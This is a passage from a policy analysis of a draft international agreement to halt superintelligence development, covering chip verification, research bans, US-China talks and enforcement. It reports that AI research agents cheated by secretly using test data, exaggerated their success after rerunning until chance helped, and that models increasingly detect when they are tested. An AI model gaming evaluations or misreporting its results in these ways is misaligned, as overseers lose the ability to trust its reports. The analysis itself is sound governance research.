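A government that secretly kept 10,000 H100s could perform 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, over 300 times the Strict Threshold and about a third of Aguirre's cap. The chips could also run about 100,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, under the same assumptions as before, so they would matter even if nobody used them to train a large model. At 2025 prices they would cost about $310 million, which many governments could afford. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had brought 66 times as much computing power into China by the end of 2025.

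Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 7 megawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double that, according to *AI Chip Owners*, or multiply it by 2.5, according to another Epoch AI estimate, which brings the whole site to between 14 and 17.5 megawatts. A site with newer chips would need less, because they do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the site would need 11 megawatts.

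That is enough power for several thousand homes, but many factories use as much. The MIRI draft rates both satellites and power data as very useful at this size. They would probably work well for finding a new building with its own substation, but much less well for finding chips in an existing factory or an ordinary data centre. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 50,000 chips is consistent with this. Inspectors could probably use satellite pictures to list places to visit, but they would need other evidence to choose among them.

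Sales records might help find hidden chips, if the chips had ever appeared in them. A government that began diverting chips before the agreement could have removed them from the records years earlier, and one that made its own chips might never have recorded them honestly. Spies might intercept messages or recruit someone at the site where the chips are kept.

Staff might also report the site. If 100 people knew its purpose and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18 percent. The true figures could be lower, because fear and loyalty affect everyone at a site at once. Baker and colleagues are also unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

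A site with 1,000 H100s would be much harder to find. It would need less than 2 megawatts, and the MIRI draft does not list power data as useful at that size. In a year it could still perform 3.2 × 10^25 operations, about eight times the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, in about two years this site could do what the larger site can do now. Inspectors could probably tolerate a few hidden sites of this size at the start of a halt, but not for long if research continued.

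### Tests of whether verification is good enough

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the IAEA's tools could be applied to AI. The IAEA's standard for nuclear material specifies both an amount to detect and a time limit for detecting it. A halt would need a similar standard, such as finding any hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents within a month. Governments could then test whether their inspectors met it.

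1. Count the chips. Inspectors would compare factory records with the chips they had seen, and the unexplained difference would have to be less than one hidden site. For a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 10,000 is 0.05 percent. The public estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly have a range of about a factor of two, so only the manufacturers' own records could be precise enough.
2. Hide some clusters. A red team with a government's resources would set up sites of different sizes without telling the inspectors where they were. Ten successes out of ten would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that inspectors find at least 74 percent of such sites, so governments would have to repeat the exercise many times.
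3. Cheat at a monitored site. Another team would try to train a prohibited model in a working data centre for several months. The inspectors would have to catch it without accusing too many honest operators. If they checked 1,000 sites every week and 1 percent of the checks gave a false alarm, they would have 520 false alarms a year, while the MIRI draft lets a country refuse more than twenty challenge inspections.
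4. Try to steal secrets through the equipment. American and Chinese engineers would each attack the devices and the jointly trusted data centre, looking for ways to copy a model or fake a result. Both governments would have to accept the findings.
5. Repeat the tests at full size. A system that works on one rack may fail in a building with hundreds of thousands of chips, where parts break every day and operators constantly move work from one machine to another.

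## Could research be restricted and the restriction checked?

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute, because better algorithms would gradually weaken a compute limit. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary.

Some research would make inspections harder. A data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity, so it is easier to hide. Methods for training one model across many small sites would let a developer avoid monitored buildings.

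### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII of the MIRI draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed.
2. Methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
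4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The rules could also cover other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, so the draft makes each government responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory.

Every member would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers working near the boundary and to punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who make a restricted discovery by accident. The draft leaves the penalties to each country. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

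The draft would leave research on particular applications legal. It would also let the Technical Body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above the Strict Threshold.

The Technical Body's research division, where each member would have a representative, would set the exact boundaries and could propose new definitions as AI changed. It would need to do so because nobody can list every important discovery in advance. But until the division published its decisions, researchers could not tell how large an improvement had to be to count as "significant" or "dramatic".

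### Three cases at the boundary

A more efficient training method seems to be the easiest case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a recent example, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Because SDPO is a method for training general-purpose models, the draft would restrict it if the gain were large enough. But many improvements are small. A method that cut the necessary compute by 5 percent would hardly be "dramatic", yet fourteen such savings would together halve it. The division would therefore have to restrict small improvements too, which would cover most research on how to train general models.

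Interpretability research is harder to classify, and Article VIII does not mention it. It examines what happens inside a model, partly to find out whether the model has dangerous goals, but the same techniques can improve a model. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data or even the network's design. The division could allow researchers to study finished models under monitoring and forbid them to use the results in training. But once a study was public, someone could secretly use it to build a better model. If the division kept such studies unpublished, it would slow safety research.

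The draft explicitly permits narrow medical models, such as one that reads scans. If a hospital used 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train such a model, it would still need the inspectors' approval, though the Technical Body could tell them to presume in favour of medical projects. The hospital could use only techniques on the approved list. If its engineers invented a training technique that worked equally well on general models, they might have to report it and keep it secret, but they could go on using existing techniques to build the medical model.

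### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with research restrictions, whatever research they banned. It considers three kinds of violator. A secret state project would be good at security and might have a data centre that inspectors did not know about. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled, but well known to inspectors and generally law-abiding. Academics and others with few resources might continue for ideological reasons, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

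The table lists Scher's 28 mechanisms, with the highest priority first in each group. The order comes from informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, without scoring them.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' emphasis on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
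| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements by several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records disclosed on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
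| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; detection of forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI able to do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |

Five of these, including the whole last group, make violations less likely. That should give other countries some confidence, even though it is not verification in the usual sense.

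The first method for finding secret projects is whistleblowing. Scher's model for this is an American programme that pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies would look for suspicious chip rentals and hiring. Inspectors would interview researchers about their work since the ban, perhaps with an official from the researchers' own country present to prevent abuse. An international judge could approve searches of homes, offices and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections at short notice, but no country has ever requested one. Officials might also run sting operations, pretending to recruit for a secret project to see who accepts.

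A company that declared itself would face closer checks. An AI system could read its code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see the company's secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the check. Full-time auditors could work on site, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. A simpler measure, though it would do little against a competent cheat, is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way.

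Testing models for unexplained improvement is among the weakest ways to check a restriction on research, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An unexpected score could justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

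Checking large training runs for new methods is one of the more promising ideas. A hidden group could discover a better algorithm on a few secret chips, but it would need thousands of chips to get the full benefit, and most of those would be in monitored buildings. Inspectors there would compare the code of each large training run with the methods known when the halt began. An unfamiliar method that would improve general AI would be evidence of illegal research. MIRI's approved list would work in the same way. Neither would help if the group also had enough secret chips for the final training run.

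Scher suggests that governments might keep new models from doing AI research by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of research ability. But evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A list of approved models for monitored chips would have the same weakness.

Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be most effective against secret projects, while automated checks on code and model use would work best for declared organisations. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews quickly, but checks on chip use need much more development.

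Secret data centres are the hardest unsolved problem. Scher cites Peter Barnett, another author of the MIRI draft, who studied the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods came from work that needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the number the draft would let anyone own without declaring them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group would still need more chips to find out which ones work at larger scale.

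Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mainly because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a gain that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. But the guess depends on credible enforcement, and a state's own laws would not deter it from running a secret project. Scher is also unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

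### How many people could do the research

The MIRI draft relies on the small number of people with the necessary skills, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". It counts 2,708 contributors named in publications from six leading developers, but estimates a total of about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists. The core group may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

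Wider definitions produce much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take 20 interviews each working day, and interviewing 70,000 would take 280. Both are feasible for an international agency. Interviewing a million would take 4,000 a day, which is a good reason to monitor chip companies instead of interviewing all their employees.

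The figure of 5,000 is probably too low for a research ban because it covers people who build frontier models with the resources of large companies. Barnett's finding suggests that others could test useful ideas on a few chips, so the conference figure may be closer to the number inspectors would need to watch. Over a halt of several decades, new people would also learn the skills, even if universities stopped teaching restricted methods. The premise is still useful for finding large projects, which would need to recruit from a fairly small group.

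### When AI does the research

AI could make the number of human researchers much less important. An illegal project could copy a capable model thousands of times, and no copy would change jobs or report the project to inspectors. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, which is an advantage for inspectors.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, of Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults and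 worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using data from the tests.

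This study is worrying for anyone enforcing a research ban. Each attempt used one chip for about 30 minutes, or roughly 10^18 FLOP. That is a ten-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold, so inspectors of training runs would never see such an attempt.

Agents have been much worse at inventing methods. Owen and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which neither had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have copied older methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and then exaggerated their success. Newer models also failed to match SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

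The difference probably comes from the tasks. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a clear score, a large literature of methods to adapt, and many quick attempts, while Owen and Bye asked for something new. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found that none of its autonomous research runs produced a fundamentally new method. A secret project that relied on these models alone would probably combine known methods well but rarely find a breakthrough.

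That may still be enough to weaken a halt, and newer systems may do better. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague request. Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its research. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the few decisions left to them may be the most important.

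METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which gives only a rough idea of the combined effect. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR only tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). These gains came from people and AI working together with a great deal of compute, so a hidden group would probably gain less.

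For now, a secret project would benefit from skilled researchers, and interviews and whistleblowers could help find them. If AI became able to invent methods reliably, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on finding chips and monitoring what models did.

### How earlier restrictions fared

The closest legal precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. Since 1946, it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

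Secrecy probably slowed other countries' efforts to build nuclear weapons, but it did not stop them. They also needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. A stolen AI algorithm would be easier to use because a country could run it on ordinary commercial chips.

Cryptography is a less encouraging example. Until 1996, American export rules classed encryption as a military item, and officials placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patent applications over the decades. Academics still published the basic ideas of public-key encryption in the 1970s. Like AI algorithms, these ideas were easy to copy, and software based on them now protects ordinary internet traffic.

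Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some of the most dangerous, such as cloning toxin genes. Governments later relaxed many of the rules as most of the work proved safer than scientists had feared. Asilomar suggests that researchers will accept limits on particular experiments, but a ban on better general-purpose AI would stop the main work of a whole industry.

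The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 helped to expose the programme. This supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows that a state can keep a very large project secret for more than a decade.

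### The National Security Agency and cryptography

In December 2026 newspapers reported an attempt to restrict AI research in the United States. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated with it.

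*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results. VandeHei compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and said the agency sometimes slowed the release of AI models. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

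The companies neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They argued that the research gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

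The episode partly supports both sides of the debate about research bans. The government and a few companies kept important findings secret for months, which is easier when few organisations can do the work. But two companies made such discoveries independently, so others probably could too. And if the administration did ask for a pause, the public still does not know whether the companies complied, and a foreign government would need much better evidence of compliance than the public has.

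### Scientific freedom and safety research

A research ban would punish people for developing and sharing ideas, including some that might have been useful or harmless. It could also discourage legal work, because a cautious university might avoid anything near a vague boundary. Article VIII lets researchers ask where the boundary lies but gives them no right to appeal. Scher warns that without safeguards, officials could misuse the checks to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

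Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that the danger from superintelligence justifies a similar exception. They hope a ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they concede it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". An independent court that could overturn the Technical Body's rulings would reduce the risk of abuse. But the court would have to examine dangerous discoveries in secret, so the public could not fully judge its decisions.

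Safety researchers object more specifically that many of their methods are training methods, and that some also make models more useful. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues used an AI agent to train a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. Its scores on the ten faults tested approached those of the released model, though the training used a hundredth to a thousandth of the data that published methods use for alignment. The experiment covered only those faults, but a technique that works for good behaviour with so little data might also work for other skills. An official could reasonably classify such a technique as either safety research or a restricted improvement in training.

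The draft could allow much of this work under monitoring, and small experiments would not need approval as training runs. Researchers would still need to know whether their methods were legal. The Technical Body could help by approving some kinds of work in advance, such as safety tests and interpretability studies of existing models, and by answering other requests within a fixed number of days.

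## Would states join, and could the agreement be enforced?

Inspectors can count chips and interview researchers only where a government lets them in. A government will let them in if it expects to be better off under a halt than in a race, and believes its rivals will stop too.

### When halting is each side's best choice

A simple game shows how these two conditions interact. Two rival states each choose whether to halt or continue. Suppose a state gains 100 points if it is the first to build a superintelligence it can control, loses 50 if its rival is first, and loses 1,000 if superintelligence kills everyone. If both halt, each scores 0. If both continue, each has an even chance of being first. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. The table gives one state's average score, depending on how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is.

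| Outcome for one state | Leader puts the risk at 5 percent | Leader puts the risk at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It continues, the rival halts | +45 | −120 |
| It halts, the rival continues | −98 | −240 |
| Both continue | −26 | −180 |

A leader who puts the risk at 5 percent does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. Two such leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they will race and score −26 each, although both would have preferred to halt together.

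At a 20 percent risk, a joint halt is the best outcome for each side, and neither gains by cheating. But a leader who expects the rival to continue will continue too, because continuing scores −180 and halting alone scores −240. With these numbers, a leader will halt only if they think the rival is more than one-third likely to halt too. At a 10 percent risk, the figure on which Scher and colleagues base their case, that likelihood must exceed 87 percent. So the less a government fears superintelligence, the more assurance it needs that its rival will halt. Below about 9 percent, a government would gain by cheating even if it were certain the rival had stopped.

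Inspections can still deter such a government if they make cheating likely to fail. Suppose inspectors who catch a cheat in time can end the project and impose sanctions worth 50 points. For the leader at 5 percent, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 47 percent. Imperfect inspections might therefore be good enough, though everyone would remain exposed to a government that cheated anyway and wasn't caught.

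A large lead makes agreement harder. If one state has a 90 percent chance of winning and its leader puts the risk at 5 percent, the race is worth +31 to that state. It will refuse to halt even with perfect verification, while its rival, for which the race is worth −83, would welcome a halt. If the stronger state's leader puts the risk at 20 percent, the race is worth −132 to that state and both sides want to stop.

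Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Neither government has offered to halt since then, but they have begun to talk. They held their first exchange on AI under their trade-talks mechanism in September 2026, according to a report on a Chinese commerce ministry briefing (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). On the day of that briefing, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline for AI. Guo declined to confirm it and referred the question to other departments (Yicai, 2026, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*).

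The confirmation came after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as it does in the White House accord. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

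An incident earlier in the year shows why such a channel might be useful. During the conflict with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts. Aircraft had taken off to intercept the ship before a senior analyst noticed the error. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says CNN revealed this a week before the summit's results came out. Neither government has linked the incident to the summit. The commentary adds that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

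American officials have been explicit about the limits of this cooperation. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release, but he did not commit to slowing development.

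Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work.

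Chinese officials sound more favourable to international rules, though they have different rules in mind from MIRI's. On 28 September Guo said that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of a fair system of AI governance and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In November another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed, exclusive" circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China would hold one of the two seats on MIRI's proposed Council, but the Council would still fit badly with China's stated position because no other country would have a vote.

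Outside government, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the US next discuss a more specific topic, what developers must do before they release a system. This would still regulate releases but not training.

China's warmer tone is weak evidence that its leaders fear superintelligence more, because in the game above the state that is behind wants a halt more than the state that is ahead, even when both see the same risk. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence, but none of these statements contains one.

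### How long an American pause would last before China caught up

Scher and colleagues based their 2025 estimate of about six months on comparing published models, and the published models of 2026 are also close. In an online arena where users choose between two answers, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index cited by Huxiu. A 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. In September, American models held the top six places, but seven or eight of the top 20 were Chinese.

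These scores do not measure the American lead in months. They are based on users' judgments of everyday answers, which reveal little about a model's ability to do research or work alone for days. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The lead in unreleased models could therefore be much longer than the lead in the public rankings.

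Chinese developers may also depend partly on the American models they are trying to match. In September three American government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. If the accusation is right, those companies would have no newer American models to copy during an American pause. They could still reach the present frontier fairly quickly, but might then advance more slowly.

Six months remains a reasonable guess for published models, with a wide margin of error. Models now progress more in six months than they did in 2025. At the recent rate, the length of tasks they can complete grows 2.8-fold in that time, compared with 1.8-fold at the earlier rate. A government that paused alone would therefore give up more, which strengthens the case for stopping together.

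### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It could offer to relax these restrictions if China accepted inspections, and keep them if China refused. The MIRI draft would restrict chip sales to every country that did not join the agreement.

The latest restriction took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (November 2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected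 the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in foreign data centres.

That is real leverage, but it reduces trust. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a government that tightens chip controls on the day of a summit wants a halt to make its lead permanent. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks. The two governments have therefore not discussed trading chips for inspections, the exchange that would make the most sense.

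The rule could also make a later agreement harder to verify. If Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled or Huawei-made ones, outsiders will know less about China's computing power than before. But operators will have to find out which customers use their chips and for how much work, and inspectors would need the same records during a halt.

American leverage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips, so an American government that wanted to trade access to chips for inspections would do better to offer it soon.

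### Countries that stay outside

If the United States and China did agree, they would still have to deal with countries that had not joined. MIRI says in a post that a single careless project in a non-member country could undo the restraint of all the members. Even without such a project, companies in member countries could move forbidden research abroad, and skilled researchers could emigrate. AI services from non-member countries could also undercut businesses that had to pay for inspections.

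The draft includes incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's monitored data centres for applications such as medical research, and poorer countries would get technical help and have part of their costs paid by richer ones. Members would also refuse to import AI services developed in non-member countries.

Members would refuse to sell chips to non-members, who then could not replace the ones that wore out, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. The ban on assisting forbidden research would apply to members' citizens wherever they went. Researchers who left to work for a foreign project would risk arrest, but they could get funded posts in safer work if they stayed.

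This would probably work against most countries. MIRI points out that nearly every country with many advanced chips depends on trade with the United States, China or both. If the two acted together, few governments could refuse without serious harm to their economies. The pressure would be much weaker if either quietly helped a friendly state evade it.

A reader of another MIRI post asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money, smuggling experience and no interest in signing treaties. One of the draft's authors replied that owners could still use their chips legally under monitoring, so a cartel would not find large numbers of abandoned chips for sale. The author added that a cartel would struggle to recruit the few people with the right skills. Both points are sensible, but they assume a project would still need many chips and skilled people.

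If a country continued anyway, members would turn to trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such measures were not enough to stop North Korea. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the country withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon, but North Korea kept building weapons.

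### Protective Actions and the risk of war

Article XII of the draft deals with a project that sanctions have not stopped. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state or other group is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take Protective Actions. These include hacking to sabotage the project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force. The target may be a member, a non-member or a country that has left the agreement.

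The article also sets limits. Except in emergencies, members must try peaceful measures first. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must try to spare civilians. The attacker may not annex territory or use the operation to change a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, but may delay doing so if security requires it. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can punish a member that misused the article.

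Scher and colleagues regard such an attack as self-defence, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. They argue that governments that understood the danger would be ready to use force even without a treaty, and that clear rules would deter violators and make misuse less likely. In the post on cheating, MIRI imagines the coalition threatening to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refuses monitoring, even if that country saw this as "provocation for military retaliation".

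The legal argument is doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer would extend this to a data centre that might produce a dangerous system in a year. Members could agree among themselves to read the Charter more broadly, but a non-member would not have agreed to that reading, and Article XII's promise not to retaliate binds only members.

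The draft's examples also give little reassurance that the agreement could be enforced against nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions but no bombing of its arsenal. A government might conclude that it should acquire nuclear weapons before it starts an AI project.

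A threat against a nuclear power might also fail because nobody believes it. If the coalition then carried it out, it could cause the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. Whether that risk is worth taking again depends on the disputed probability that a rival's project would kill everyone. Someone who thinks this is almost certain may accept a substantial chance of nuclear war to stop the project, but someone who puts the probability at 5 percent should not.

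Advocates can reply that the coalition would rarely face this choice, because it could deny a nuclear-armed state the chips it needs. Russia, for example, has thousands of nuclear weapons but cannot make advanced AI chips. Cutting off its supply might delay a Russian project for years without the use of force.

This reply does not apply to the United States and China. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would face a nuclear power that already had an enormous stock of chips. Sabotage might delay the violator's project, as in the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, but no coalition could safely force either country to comply. The agreement would have to depend on each government believing that winning the race would be a disaster for itself as well.

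### What earlier treaties achieved

Arms control has worked better than sceptics often assume. About 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was only part of the reason, since many countries felt safe enough under American or Soviet protection to go without nuclear weapons. But it made going without them the normal choice and gave governments a way to check whether their neighbours were complying.

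The checks had gaps. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, yet they discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material. The first AI inspections would probably have gaps too, but negotiators could not count on having six years to fix them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more troubling case because the Soviet Union had been one of the main sponsors of the treaty it broke. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating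 too. This suggests that fear of a rival's cheating helped to sustain a programme that inspections might have made unnecessary.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did include inspections, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. They were much less successful with what governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. The convention's members punished Syria by taking away its voting rights. The United States, Britain and France struck Syrian sites with missiles in 2018, without the Security Council's approval.

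Large-scale AI training is easier to police than biological weapons, because a bioweapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine plant. It is closer to nuclear weapons in that it needs scarce inputs.

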